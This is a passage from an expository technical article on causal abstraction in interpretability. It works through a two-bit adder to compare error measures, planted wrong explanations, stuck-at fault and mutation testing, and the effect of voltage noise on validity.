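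In the high-level model, A is 1, B is 0, Carry-in is 0 and the intervention sets Internal carry to 1. The ones digits total 1, so the ones digit of Sum is 1. The twos digits are both 0, and adding the forced carry gives 1, so the twos digit of Sum is 1 and there is nothing to carry out. Sum is again 3 and Carry-out is again 0, so the condition holds in this case.

Matching outputs is a much weaker test. A rival high-level model, the shortcut model, can have the same six variables and the same map. It calculates Internal carry by the same rule, but nothing else depends on that variable, because it calculates Sum and Carry-out directly from the total of A, B and Carry-in. It gives the right answer and the right internal carry on all 32 ordinary additions. But forcing the internal carry to 1 during 1 + 0 changes the circuit's sum to 3, while the shortcut model's stays at 1. Forcing the carry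 to 0 and then to 1 in each of the 32 additions gives 64 cases, and the shortcut model is wrong in the 32 where the forced carry differs from the natural one.

Some low-level interventions have no high-level match, and the consistency condition does not cover them. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups, where the high-level model records only each group's total and who won. In both models, a researcher can change which advertisements the campaign runs, but forcing one particular voter to vote yes has no clear equivalent in the high-level model. Similarly, a researcher could force one of the adder's two sum wires and let the circuit calculate the other, but the high-level model can only set Sum as a whole.

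### Why the definition is so strict

Beckers and Halpern based this definition on a looser one that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. Under the earlier definition, one model is an "exact transformation" of another if the probabilities of outcomes match under every permitted intervention. Beckers and Halpern objected that models can meet this condition and still differ in important ways.

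One of Beckers and Halpern's objections is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference between two models. For example, the sum output of a half-adder is a XOR b. Suppose that b comes from outside the model and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sum is then 1 half the time, whatever a is, so a model in which a has no effect on the sum gets every probability right. Yet for either value of b, changing a changes the sum. They therefore require the two models to agree for every setting of the outside factors.

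Beckers and Halpern also object that the older definition lets people choose how interventions match separately from how states match. Someone could then defend the shortcut model by matching "hold the carry wire at 1 during 1 + 0" with "set Internal carry to 1 and Sum to 3", which builds the right answer into the intervention. They remove this freedom by deriving how interventions match from the map between states.

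Beckers and Halpern's strictest versions of abstraction are strong and constructive abstraction. Strong abstraction covers every possible high-level intervention rather than a chosen list. Constructive abstraction also requires each high-level variable to have its own separate group of low-level variables. They expect the constructive version to be the most useful in practice, and all ten systems in the benchmark by Méloux and colleagues meet its definition. The theory is still developing, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) discusses their conjecture that, in effect, strong abstractions are always constructive.

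Geiger and colleagues claim that this theory can serve as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They express many of the field's methods as tests of whether a simple causal model is an abstraction of a network. Comparing outputs, for instance, tests a high-level model with only two variables, an input and an output. Expressing the methods this way makes clear what each one leaves untested, but it doesn't show that any particular network has a simple valid abstraction.

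The extended theory also covers networks that spread one concept over many neurons that also help to represent other concepts. The adder's map can assign each wire to a single variable, but a network may need a change of coordinates before such a map is possible.

### Checking every intervention

The high-level model of the adder is small enough to test completely. An intervention can set A to any of four values or leave it alone, which makes five options. B and Sum also have five options each, and the three carries have three each. The number of possible interventions is therefore

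5 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 3,375

including the one that leaves everything alone.

Many of these are redundant. Setting A to 2 changes nothing when A is already 2, so it is enough to try all 32 settings of the inputs with each of the 45 options for the other three variables, for a total of 1,440 cases.

If the wires are at exactly 0 or 1, even this is more than necessary. Neither model contains a loop, so a researcher can check each high-level rule separately, for every setting of the variables it uses. The 32 ordinary additions check the rule for Internal carry. Repeating them with Internal carry held at 0 and then at 1 takes another 64 runs and checks the rules for Sum and Carry-out. If the two models agree on all 96 runs, they agree under every combination of interventions.

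The choice of runs matters. One benchmark measure, adapted from a program-analysis technique called Symbion, also tries every possible input but compares only the outputs. For the adder, those inputs are the 32 ordinary additions, so the shortcut model would get a perfect score.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

Larger systems have too many possible interventions to try them all, so Méloux and colleagues sample them. Their measure is the Causal Abstraction Error, or CAE:

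CAE = average of D( H(i), τ(L(j, u)) )

D measures how far apart the two results are, and u stands for outside randomness that affects the low-level model. The average is over randomly drawn values of i, j and u. A researcher can compare all the high-level variables or only some of them. In the example of 1 + 0 with a forced carry, the correct model and the circuit both give a Sum of 3, so D is 0. The shortcut model gives 1, so D is 4 if it is the squared difference between the sums, or 1 if it only records a mismatch.

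There are two ways to sample the interventions. Top-down sampling starts with the high-level model and chooses how many variables to set, then which ones, then a value for each, uniformly at random at each step. It then chooses a matching state of the wires, such as 0.97 on the carry wire for an internal carry of 1. Bottom-up sampling chooses wire states directly and uses the map to find the corresponding high-level intervention. Both methods can also disturb unmapped variables, the parts that an explanation leaves out.

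Méloux and colleagues note that the top-down and bottom-up errors are zero for the same models but can differ for a wrong model. In their gene network, one gene has levels 0, 1 and 2, and only level 2 counts as "on". Top-down sampling would choose "on" half the time, whereas sampling evenly among the three levels would choose it a third of the time. When they reversed the high-level rule for this network, the top-down error was higher than the bottom-up error. They explain that top-down sampling set the abstract states that expose the mistake, while bottom-up sampling reached only the low-level states that the inputs produce.

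Because the adder's interventions can all be listed, the exact error that a sampled score estimates can be calculated. Let D be 1 if any high-level variable differs and 0 otherwise. If all 3,375 interventions are equally likely, and inputs left alone take each value equally often, the shortcut model's exact error is 1/9, or 11.1%. Under the top-down scheme, with no limit on how many variables it can set at once, the exact error is 35/288, or 12.2%. The correct model scores 0 either way. Méloux and colleagues use 1,000 samples at a time on this circuit, which would typically give a score within about one percentage point of the exact figure. They repeat this 100 times to study how the measures behave, but to decide whether one explanation of this adder is valid, trying all 3,375 interventions would be less work and would give a definite answer.

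Méloux and colleagues prove that when one abstraction is built on another, as when transistors form gates and gates form an adder, the overall CAE is at most the sum of the CAEs of the individual steps. If the step from transistors to gates has an error of 0.02 and the step from gates to numbers has an error of 0.03, the error from transistors to numbers is at most 0.05. The proof assumes that D is the total variation distance between probability distributions and that the interventions sampled at each level are compatible.

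### Average error and worst-case error

An average can hide a rare mistake. Suppose a high-level model is correct except that it gives the wrong Sum for 3 + 3 + 1 when the internal carry is 0. The mistake never appears in ordinary use, because 3 + 3 + 1 always produces an internal carry of 1, so only an intervention can expose it. It affects 3 of the 1,440 cases, an average error of about 0.2%. If all interventions are equally likely, a test of 1,000 random ones has about a 12% chance of missing it.

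Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, instead define the overall error as the largest error that any intervention in the set produces, although they note that an average may suit other purposes. If a mismatch counts as 1, this worst-case error is 1 for both this nearly correct model and the shortcut model.

An explanation's error can be measured as an average over interventions, weighted by how likely each is assumed to be, or as the largest error under any intervention. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) defines both, first for the worst low-level intervention and then using a probability distribution over interventions. Ranking two imperfect explanations requires something like an average, because their worst-case errors may be equally bad. Anyone who plans to rely on an explanation in every situation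 needs the worst case, which shows whether the explanation ever fails and how badly.

Méloux and colleagues chose the average because it is easier to estimate by sampling. This is a good practical reason, since the largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. But the CAE then depends on how interventions are sampled, and a sampled CAE of exactly zero means only that no sampled intervention exposed a mistake.

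A low error of either kind doesn't show that an explanation is informative. In an example from Zennaro and colleagues, a simple model linking smoking to health has an error of about 0.385 as an abstraction of a more detailed model of lung cancer. A model with only one variable has an error of zero, because it contains no causal relationships. They therefore define further measures of how much detail is lost when the high-level result is translated back into the detailed model. For the adder, knowing that A is 2 determines both of its bits but not the exact voltages.

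### What interchange intervention accuracy leaves out

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of state swaps after which the circuit and the high-level model give the same output. On the adder, take 1 + 0 as the base and 1 + 1 as the source. The source has an internal carry of 1, and copying it into the base makes the circuit output 3. The same swap in the high-level model also gives 3, so it counts as a success.

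With 32 possible bases and 32 possible sources, there are 1,024 ways to swap the adder's internal carry. The correct model passes them all, so its IIA is 100%. The shortcut model fails the half in which the base and source have different carries, so its IIA is 50%. It passes the other half because those swaps replace the carry with the same value and change nothing. Geiger and colleagues point out that if every base is its own source, IIA is the accuracy of the outputs.

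To show what a complete check looks like, Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would follow a known procedure. Given two pairs of shapes, the procedure decides whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. This high-level model has one intermediate variable for each pair, recording whether its shapes match. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for swapping one intermediate variable, and 531,441 for swapping both. The paper's code verifies that the network and the procedure agree in every case.

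A high-level model can contain a mistake and still have perfect IIA, because IIA compares only outputs. For example, a model of the adder could set Internal carry to 0 when there is a carry and 1 when there isn't, then reverse it in the later rules. Every swap would give the right output, so IIA would be 100%. But the value map maps a carry wire near 1 to 1, while this model gives 0, so the consistency condition fails at the internal carry. CAE detects this if the comparison includes that variable.

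Validity always depends on a particular map. The model is only using an odd label, and it would be valid under a map that reads the carry wire the other way round. IIA requires a researcher to say which part of the system holds a variable, but not what each of that part's states means. Geiger and colleagues get the meanings from ordinary runs, so a low-level state stands for whatever value the high-level variable has on the same input. States that no input produces get no meaning, and swaps of this kind never test them.

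### How engineers prove that two circuits agree

Hardware engineers face a similar problem when they replace one description of a circuit with another, and they often solve it by proof. Ecker and colleagues write the condition for equivalence roughly like this:

for every legal input x, obs(H, x) = obs(L, m(x))

The function m translates the high-level inputs into low-level ones, and obs selects the behaviour the engineer cares about. Engineers first have to match the two interfaces, including the width and encoding of each signal, because otherwise they may prove the wrong relationship. Matching the interfaces is much like choosing an abstraction map.

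A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. An adder for two 64-bit numbers and a carry-in has 2¹²⁹ possible inputs, or about 7 × 10³⁸. In *Coquet*, Braibant (2011) used the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that a ripple-carry adder of any width adds correctly. The proof is by induction on the width, and its main step shows that adding the lower digits, passing the carry on and then adding the higher digits gives the same result as adding the whole numbers at once. Like Méloux and colleagues, Braibant needs a translation from groups of wires to numbers to state this.

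Equivalence of this kind covers every input but usually reveals little about the mechanism. Ecker and colleagues note that two equivalent models may have different intermediate values, and that engineers often prefer to compare only external behaviour because they may want to replace a slow adder with a fast one that works differently. Braibant also verified a faster adder that splits the numbers in half and computes each half's sum both with and without an incoming carry, before the actual carry is available. Its specification uses the same addition function as the ripple-carry adder's, and Braibant notes that neither specification reveals how the circuit works inside.

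Proof can also establish validity under interventions, if engineers apply it to the parts of a circuit as well as to the whole. Braibant proved that a full adder gives the right digit and carry for any three input bits. This proof covers the left-hand full adder whether its incoming carry comes from the right-hand one or is set by a researcher. The 96 runs on the two-bit adder work for the same reason. A trained network has no separate parts specified in advance, and its internal signals can take too many values to list, so measures such as CAE and IIA rely on samples.

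## Deliberately wrong explanations

A researcher who can only sample interventions can't tell from a low error alone whether an explanation is right or the test was too weak to find its mistakes. The researcher can check this by deliberately adding a mistake to the explanation and running the same test again. If the error stays low, the test can't detect mistakes of that kind, so the original explanation's low error is no evidence that it is free of them.

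Testing a measure only on correct explanations cannot show whether it detects wrong ones. For example, comparing outputs gives a perfect score both to the correct model of the two-bit adder and to the shortcut model, in which nothing depends on the internal carry. Testing this comparison on a hundred systems, always with a correct explanation, would never reveal the problem. The wrong explanations also need to differ from one another, because a measure can catch one kind of mistake and miss another.

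The mistake can be in the abstraction map instead of the explanation's rules. In the gene network that Méloux and colleagues use, a signal from one cell switches on a gene in the cells next to it. One wrong explanation keeps this rule but changes the map to read the gene in two cells that are not next to the signalling cell.

### Planted faults in chips and programs

Engineers who test chips have worked this way for decades. A factory needs a short list of input patterns that will reveal a defective chip. To judge a list, engineers simulate defects and count how many the patterns detect. Real defects vary too much to simulate one by one, so engineers simulate a simple substitute, the stuck-at fault, in which one line of the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the gates do. Meixner, writing about the history of digital testing, traces the term to a 1959 paper by R. D. Eldred.

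Some physical defects behave this way. *Digital Logic Testing and Testability* (Debany, 1991) gives the example of a broken line in an older type of chip, where leakage current from the next gate keeps the line at 1. It also counts the possible faults in a real four-bit arithmetic logic unit with 112 gates. The unit has 261 lines, so there are 522 ways for one line to stick and 135,720 ways for two to stick at once. The number grows rapidly for three or more.

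The two-bit adder has fifteen wires and therefore thirty faults of this kind. Three additions are enough to catch them all:

- 3 + 3
- 3 + 0 with a carry coming in
- 0 + 1

Each of the thirty faults changes the answer to at least one of these sums. For example, if the internal carry sticks at 0, 3 + 3 comes out as 4. If it sticks at 1, 0 + 1 comes out as 3.

The shortcut model gets all three of these additions right, so they are a poor test of an explanation, even though they are an excellent test of the chip. Debany calls a failure undetectable if no possible test can make it produce a wrong output, and someone who only wants to add numbers has little reason to worry about such a failure. But an explanation can be wrong about how the circuit works inside even if every output is right.

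Méloux and colleagues apply the stuck-at fault to the 6502 processor by holding bit 7 of the accumulator register at 0. This is the highest of the register's eight bits and is worth 128, so 200 becomes 72, while 100 is unaffected. Half of the 256 possible values come out wrong. The fault makes a correct explanation of the chip wrong without changing the explanation, because it still describes an undamaged 6502. They make this change in both the transistor simulation and the gate simulation, and compare each with the levels above it.

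They also had to make sure the healthy chip would pass. The processor's status register has one bit that is unused and another that only reflects how the register was last saved. Comparing these bits would have made every instruction that affects the register seem not to match its description, so they ignored both. If a test includes only wrong explanations, a mistake like this could make the measure look very sensitive.

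Software testers use the same idea, which they call mutation testing. Richard Lipton proposed it in a 1971 term paper titled "Fault Diagnosis of Computer Programs". A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change. *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations* (Baldwin and Sayward, 1979) lists 23 kinds of change for Fortran programs, including replacing a plus with a minus, replacing AND with OR, and deleting a statement. The changes imitate mistakes that a good programmer might make. A set of test data is adequate if, for every mutant, at least one item makes the mutant fail or give a different result from the original. If no item does this for a given mutant, either the test data are too weak or the mutant is equivalent to the original, meaning that the change made no difference.

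Both fields assume that a test which catches simple faults will also catch complicated ones. Debany accepts a simple fault model in place of a more realistic one if it requires far fewer resources and if tests that catch nearly all of its faults also catch nearly all of the realistic ones. As some evidence that this can work, Debany cites a study of the commercial version of the same arithmetic unit, in which every set of tests that caught all the single stuck-at faults also caught more than 99.9% of the double ones. *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (Cummings, 2019) describes a similar conjecture about software from a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward.

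Méloux and colleagues give no comparable figure for explanations. Detecting one wrong gate is only a minimum requirement for a measure, because a measure that does so might still give a high score to a more elaborate misunderstanding, such as the incomplete accounts of how networks learn group operations.

### OR in place of XOR

The crudest wrong explanation in the two circuit benchmarks uses OR in place of XOR. In the half-adder, this makes the sum wrong for one of the four input pairs. When both inputs are 1, the circuit gives a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which together represent two, while the wrong explanation gives a sum of 1 and a carry of 1, which represent three. Trying all four input pairs is enough to find the error, without intervening inside the circuit.

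For the two-bit adder, Méloux and colleagues replace XOR with OR "in both the internal-carry and the sum logic". They describe the change in words but don't print the formulas, and its exact effect depends on how they wrote the rules.

The correct ones digit is a₀ XOR b₀ XOR carry-in. If both XORs become ORs, the digit is 1 whenever any of the three bits is 1. This is wrong when exactly two of them are 1, which is three of the eight combinations, or 12 of the 32 inputs. The twos digit, changed in the same way, is wrong when exactly two of a₁, b₁ and the internal carry are 1. That adds six inputs for which the ones digit was right, so the sum is wrong for 18 of the 32. For example, 1 + 1 gives 3, but 3 + 3 with a carry-in gives 7, which is correct. If only the XOR between the two digits in each column becomes an OR, and the incoming carry is still combined by XOR, the sum is wrong for 14 inputs.

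The same edit to the full adder's carry rule does nothing. In shorter notation, the rule is

carry-out = ab OR c(a XOR b)

where ab means a AND b, and c is the carry coming in. Replacing XOR with OR gives

carry-out = ab OR c(a OR b)

XOR and OR differ only when a and b are both 1, and in that case ab already makes the carry 1. The two formulas therefore agree for all eight combinations of a, b and c. Software testers would call the edited rule an equivalent mutant.

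Whether an edit is a mistake can depend on the rest of the formula. The two halves of the carry rule are never both 1, so a designer could join them with XOR instead of OR and get the same results. But changing only the inner XOR to OR in that version would be a mistake. For 1 + 1 with a carry coming in, both halves would be 1, so their XOR would wrongly give a carry of 0.

The benchmark's version is wrong because of its edited sum logic, whatever happens to the carry. If researchers had edited only the carry rule and labelled the result "wrong", a perfect measure would have given it an error of zero, and they would have counted that as a failure of the measure. They therefore need to check that each planted mistake changes the output, which for the carry rule means checking eight rows of a truth table.

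In general, no procedure can check whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Baldwin and Sayward describe a program that jumps to a routine P1, and a mutant of it that jumps to another routine, P2. The two are equivalent exactly when P1 and P2 always give the same result, and no procedure can decide that for every pair of routines. Baldwin and Sayward also report that people find it difficult and tedious to recognise equivalent mutants. Their partial solution is to borrow rules from compilers, which often replace a piece of code with a faster piece that does the same thing. The rules for when such a replacement is safe can also identify some equivalent mutants.

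### An inverted carry

In the benchmark's subtler wrong explanation of the two-bit adder, the internal carry is inverted, so it is 0 when the right-hand column carries. Later rules in the explanation undo the inversion, and every answer is still correct.

Forcing the internal carry to 1 in both the circuit and the inverted model reveals the mistake. For 1 + 0 with no carry coming in, the circuit then adds a carry to the left-hand column and gives 3. In the inverted model a 1 means no carry, so the result is 1. A researcher willing to look at the carry wire can find the mistake without intervening, because during an ordinary 1 + 0 the wire is at 0 while the model's internal carry is 1.

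Software testers similarly distinguish between checking a program's final result and checking its individual steps. Howden's *Weak Mutation Testing and Completeness of Test Sets* describes a method for constructing tests that force any statement containing a certain kind of error to act incorrectly during the run. The inverted carry rule acts incorrectly in all 32 additions, so any one of them meets this condition, but none produces a wrong answer.

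Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not detect the inverted carry because the circuit and the inverted model each copy their own carry value from the source to the base. With 1 + 1 as the source and 1 + 0 as the base, the circuit copies a 1, the inverted model copies a 0, and both output 3. The Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) detects the mistake because it uses the value map to match the two carries.

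The exact CAE of both wrong models can be calculated in the same way as for the shortcut model, with all 3,375 interventions equally likely and any disagreement counting as 1:

| High-level model | Ordinary additions with a wrong answer | Exact CAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0 of 32 | 0% |
| Shortcut | 0 of 32 | 11.1% |
| OR for every XOR | 18 of 32 | 11.9% |
| Inverted carry | 0 of 32 | 55.6% |

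The model that gets more than half of all additions wrong has a much lower error than the inverted model, which gets none wrong. This is partly because of how the interventions work. Four out of five set Sum directly, which hides any mistake in the rule for Sum. The inverted carry differs from the wire whenever an intervention doesn't set it, and often causes a mismatch downstream when one does. Even if the comparison covers only Sum and Carry-out, the inverted model's error is 22.2%. So a CAE well above zero shows that something is wrong, but its size is a poor guide to how often the explanation would mislead someone who only wanted to predict sums.

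### Mistake or relabelling

Validity depends on the map, so reading the carry wire the other way round would make the inverted model valid. Its CAE would fall from 55.6% to zero without any change to the model or the circuit.

The inverted carry may not be a mistake, because some circuits do use inverted signals. The half-adder's wire n1, for example, is at 0 exactly when there is a carry. An engineer could build a two-bit adder that sends an inverted carry from the right-hand column to the left-hand one and reverses it on arrival. This adder would give the same 32 answers as the ordinary one, and the inverted model would correctly describe it under the ordinary map.

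The inverted model and the ordinary map therefore together make a factual claim that is true of one circuit and false of another. In a circuit where high voltage means 1 on every wire, someone who believed the claim and wanted to add a carry to the left-hand column would hold the wire at 0, which would remove the carry instead. It is fair to call the claim a mistake for such a circuit, as Méloux and colleagues do.

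The case is weaker for a trained neural network, where no designer has decided which internal states stand for 1, so researchers choose the code themselves. If a model fails only because its code is backwards, it makes sense to correct the code and keep the model. IIA's failure to detect the inverted carry is then a minor defect, because IIA tests whether the structure is right under some suitable choice of labels.

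Some wrong models stay wrong however their values are relabelled. XOR gives 1 for two of the four input pairs and OR gives 1 for three, so swapping the names of 0 and 1 on the inputs, the output or both cannot turn one into the other. Relabelling doesn't fix the shortcut model either, because Sum and Carry-out do not depend on its internal carry.

### Four mistakes that ordinary outputs cannot reveal

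Méloux and colleagues also built six very small systems, each with one correct explanation and one designed to fail in a particular way. Two test what happens when an explanation leaves out a part that matters, and the other four concern parts that the explanation includes. In the table below, x is the input, m is an intermediate variable and y is the output. The last two columns show the intervention's effect on y.

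| Mistake | Real system | Wrong explanation | Intervention | y in the system | y in the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong intermediate variable | m = 2x, y = m + 3 | m = 3x, y = ⅔m + 3 | set m to 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Spurious mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | x = 1, set m to 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Wrong causal direction | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | x = 1, set m to 7 | 11 | 5 |
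| States never reached | y = 1 if m is 2 or more | y = 1 if m is 1 or more | set m to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The wrong intermediate variable is the arithmetic version of the inverted carry. The explanation sets m to one and a half times its real value, so when x is 3, m is 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation. The explanation's next rule scales m back down, so the system and the explanation both give y = 2x + 3 for every x. Comparing inputs with outputs therefore can't reveal the mistake, but measuring m during an ordinary run would.

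Setting m to the same nonzero value in both the system and the explanation reveals the mistake, because their outputs then differ by a third of m. Setting m to 0 gives 3 in both cases, so a researcher who tested parts of a system only by replacing their signals with zeros would miss the mistake. Swapping states between runs misses it too, because the system copies 2x, the explanation copies 3x, and each then applies the rule that suits its own value. As with the inverted carry, a new value map would make the explanation valid, here by multiplying the measured m by 1.5.

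In the spurious mediator explanation, x affects m, which in turn affects y. In the real system, x affects m and y separately, and m has no effect on y. Observing m doesn't reveal the error, because m has the right value for every x. Since m and y both depend on x, y can also be calculated from m in every ordinary run. Changing x doesn't reveal the error either, because m and y both change as predicted. Only an intervention that gives m a value it wouldn't have had for that x can reveal it. If the explanation were right, y would change, but in the real system it stays the same. Someone who explained a carry-lookahead adder as a ripple-carry adder would make this mistake.

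The wrong causal direction is the reverse case. The real system passes its information through m, while the explanation calculates y directly from x and treats m as a side effect. The name is slightly misleading, because the explanation omits the arrow from m to y and adds one from x to y, rather than reversing an arrow. The shortcut model of the two-bit adder makes the same mistake. The same intervention reveals it, but this time y changes in the system and not in the explanation.

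In the last system, m can hold 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the two possible inputs only produce 0 or 2. The wrong explanation differs from the real system only when m is 1, so a researcher could record the input, m and the output in every ordinary run without finding the mistake. Setting m to 1 reveals it, but a researcher who set m to random values would have a one in four chance of choosing 1 each time, and would need 11 tries to have a 95% chance of finding the mistake.

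This mistake is the easiest of the four to defend. If m is never 1, an explanation with the wrong threshold will never mislead anyone about the system in normal use, and one could argue that an intervention that creates an impossible state doesn't test how the system works. But the explanation's rule covers every value of m, and anyone who plans to alter the system, or to rely on it after part of it has failed, may need to know what happens at 1. Whether the explanation is a valid abstraction depends on which interventions one chooses to include. It is invalid if they include setting m to 1, but valid if they are limited to states that ordinary inputs produce.

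Swapping states between runs should miss this mistake, because m is never 1 in any run. It should catch the wrong causal direction, because copying m from a run with a different x changes y in the system but not in the explanation. Méloux and colleagues report the opposite for IIA in both cases and don't explain either result. For the other two systems, they report that IIA catches the spurious mediator and misses the wrong intermediate variable, as expected from its definition.

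## Voltage thresholds and added noise

For each adder, Méloux and colleagues also made a broken version by adding random noise to the circuit without changing the explanation or its map. The effect of this noise on a score depends largely on how the map turns voltages into bits.

In the half-adder, a 0 is nominally 0 V and a 1 is nominally 5 V. The value map assigns 0 to voltages from −0.5 to 0.5 V and 1 to voltages from 4.5 to 5.5 V. It assigns no value to other voltages, so a wire at 2 V or 6 V is neither 0 nor 1.

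The half-adder's high-level model has nothing between its inputs and outputs, because Méloux and colleagues treat every point inside the circuit as an internal variable. There is therefore no intermediate variable to get wrong, unlike in the two-bit adder, which has the inverted carry. Forcing the sum or the carry affects nothing else, so only the four input pairs are informative.

The half-adder does test the step from voltage to bit. The map discards the exact voltage here, so the exact voltage must make no difference. If a is at 0.3 V and b is at 4.7 V, the sum must still come out between 4.5 and 5.5 V, as it would with inputs of exactly 0 and 5 V. A working circuit passes this test because engineers design gates to behave this way.

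### Why a slightly wrong voltage does no harm

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) starts with a system that lacks this tolerance. It represents the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1 V, then passes the voltage through a chain of blocks. Some blocks copy the voltage and others invert it, turning V into 1 − V. Each block introduces a small error, which later blocks cannot detect because the wrong voltage would be correct for a slightly different picture. The errors add up and blur the picture.

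A circuit that represents only two values can correct small errors. In the lecture's convention, a gap called the forbidden zone separates the highest voltage that counts as 0 from the lowest that counts as 1. With a single threshold instead, a circuit would need expensive, precise parts to classify voltages very close to the threshold. Designers don't guarantee what a gate does with a voltage in the forbidden zone.

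Even with a gap, a gate might output a 0 that is only just low enough, and a little noise on the wire could push it into the gap before it reached the next gate. Engineers therefore set stricter limits for outputs than for inputs. Ecker and colleagues define the noise margins as the differences between the two sets of limits:

low noise margin = V_IL − V_OL

high noise margin = V_OH − V_IH

V_OL is the highest voltage a gate may output for a 0, and V_IL is the highest that the next gate must accept as a 0. V_OH and V_IH are the corresponding lowest voltages for a 1. In a worked problem from MIT's *The digital abstraction*, an inverter outputs at most 0.5 V for a 0 and at least 4 V for a 1, and it accepts inputs of at most 1 V as a 0 and at least 3.5 V as a 1. The noise margin, which is the gap between the output and input limits, is 0.5 V for both 0 and 1.

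If one of these inverters outputs 0.5 V and noise adds 0.4 V, the next inverter receives 0.9 V. That still counts as a 0, so the second inverter outputs at least 4 V and doesn't pass on the error. Ecker and colleagues use the term "restoring logic" for circuits that do this.

Restoring logic justifies the half-adder's value map. While the inputs stay within the gates' tolerance, their exact voltages don't affect the output bits. Voltages in the gap can affect them, so a map that called 2.4 V a 0 might discard relevant detail. Circuit simulators handle the same problem with a third value, X, for a signal that is unknown or in the gap. Ecker and colleagues explain that this stops the simulator from silently turning uncertainty into a definite 0 or 1.

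The benchmark's map is stricter than the engineers' convention at high voltages. In MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture, every voltage above the upper threshold counts as a 1, but the benchmark's window for a 1 ends at 5.5 V.

### What the noise does to one wire

The noise in both benchmarks follows a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. For the half-adder, Méloux and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 V to every node, including the inputs, outputs and power supply. For the two-bit adder, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 on wires whose windows extend only 0.1 either side of 0 and 1.

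The effect on a single wire is easy to calculate if the simulator adds the noise once, after the voltage has settled. A half-adder wire at 0 V is still read as a 0 only if the noise is smaller than 0.5 V (a third of a standard deviation) in either direction, which happens 26% of the time. It is misread as a 1 only if the noise is between 4.5 and 5.5 V, which is at least three standard deviations.

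| Reading of one wire | Half-adder | Two-bit adder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the right window | 26.1% | 19.7% |
| In the wrong window | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| No reading | 73.8% | 79.3% |
| Wrong bit, if the map used a single midpoint threshold | 4.8% | 10.6% |

So the noise mostly makes wires unreadable and seldom flips a bit. Half of the unreadable voltages in the half-adder aren't ambiguous. When a wire should be at 0 V, noise pushes it below −0.5 V about 37% of the time, which moves it further from a 1. The engineers' convention would count these voltages as 0, raising the share of correct readings for these wires from 26% to 63%.

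When several wires are read at once, noise is less likely to leave all the readings unchanged. If the noise on each wire is independent, the half-adder's sum and carry both keep their readings in about 7% of runs. All nine wires in the two-bit adder's map would keep theirs in about one in two million runs.

The Boolean account's score then depends heavily on how voltages with no reading are counted, which Méloux and colleagues don't specify. For one half-adder wire, counting every missing reading as a mismatch gives an error of 74%. Leaving missing readings out gives about 0.5%, because nearly all the readable voltages are right. Assigning each voltage to the nearer of 0 and 5 V gives 4.8%.

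The timing of the noise also matters. If it reached the half-adder's inputs before the gates responded, the gates would restore most of the disturbed voltages but treat a few as the wrong bit. Assuming the gates switch sharply at 2.5 V, each input would flip 4.8% of the time. Exactly one input would flip about 9% of the time, making the sum wrong, but the sum's voltage would nearly always be readable. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Non-Linear Electronic Circuits* describes an earlier proposal to exploit this effect by feeding noise into a CMOS inverter so that its output jumps between the two values.

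### Whether noise makes an explanation false

Eight of the ten benchmark systems have a noisy version, and Méloux and colleagues label all of these invalid. There is a good case for this label. The explanation of the half-adder is that the sum is a XOR b, without exceptions. If the sum wire often holds something else, anyone who relies on the explanation will make mistakes, and a useful measure should detect that. Ecker and colleagues point out that digital descriptions work because engineers keep the underlying physical effects within set bounds, and that these descriptions may fail when the effects exceed those bounds. On this view, the noisy half-adder resembles the gas that Méloux and colleagues compressed until the ideal gas law no longer held.

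Méloux and colleagues changed the circuit and left the explanation as it was. That alone is not much of a reason to object, because an explanation is only valid for a particular system, and the stuck bit in the 6502 processor also changes only the system. But the stuck bit makes the processor calculate something different, whereas the noise leaves every gate and connection in the half-adder as it was.

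Ecker and colleagues argue that a model can fail outside its intended conditions and still be accurate within them. Maxwell's equations, for example, rule out the scattering of light by light, which the ATLAS experiment at CERN has reported, but they are still accurate for ordinary circuits. They would rather ask whether a model is accurate enough for a given decision under stated conditions than whether it is true. By that standard, a high error on the noisy half-adder shows that the Boolean account doesn't work at this noise level, but doesn't show that XOR is the wrong rule.

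The objection becomes much stronger once the high-level model can include chance. The noisy circuit gives different answers for the same input on different runs, so even the best deterministic model will sometimes be wrong. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* extends the definition of validity to probabilistic models. Under every intervention, the translated low-level results must have the same probabilities as in the high-level model.

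A probabilistic model of the noisy half-adder could meet this condition, given a map with a single threshold at 2.5 V. Its rules would be that the sum is a XOR b and the carry is a AND b, except that each output is wrong 4.8% of the time, independently of the other. The model could even match the circuit run by run if each output had a noise variable with three values:

- Noise above 2.5 V makes the output 1, whatever the gates do.
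- Noise below −2.5 V makes it 0.
- Anything in between changes nothing.

XOR and AND are unchanged in this model. With the benchmark's own windows, a probabilistic model would need a third value for "no reading", which each output would take 74% of the time. That model could still be valid, but it would be of little use for finding the sum.

Models of this kind are common. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) gives an example in which the high-level effect occurs with probability 0.12 when its cause is absent and 0.62 when it is present. Some engineers deliberately build probabilistic circuits. *Ground-State Probabilistic Logic with the Simplest Binary Energy Landscape for Probabilistic Computing* (2023) describes a full adder that, given inputs 0 and 1 and a carry-in of 1, produces the correct sum and carry 99.90% of the time. The usual truth table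 lacks only an error rate, so it would be odd to call it a false explanation of that adder.

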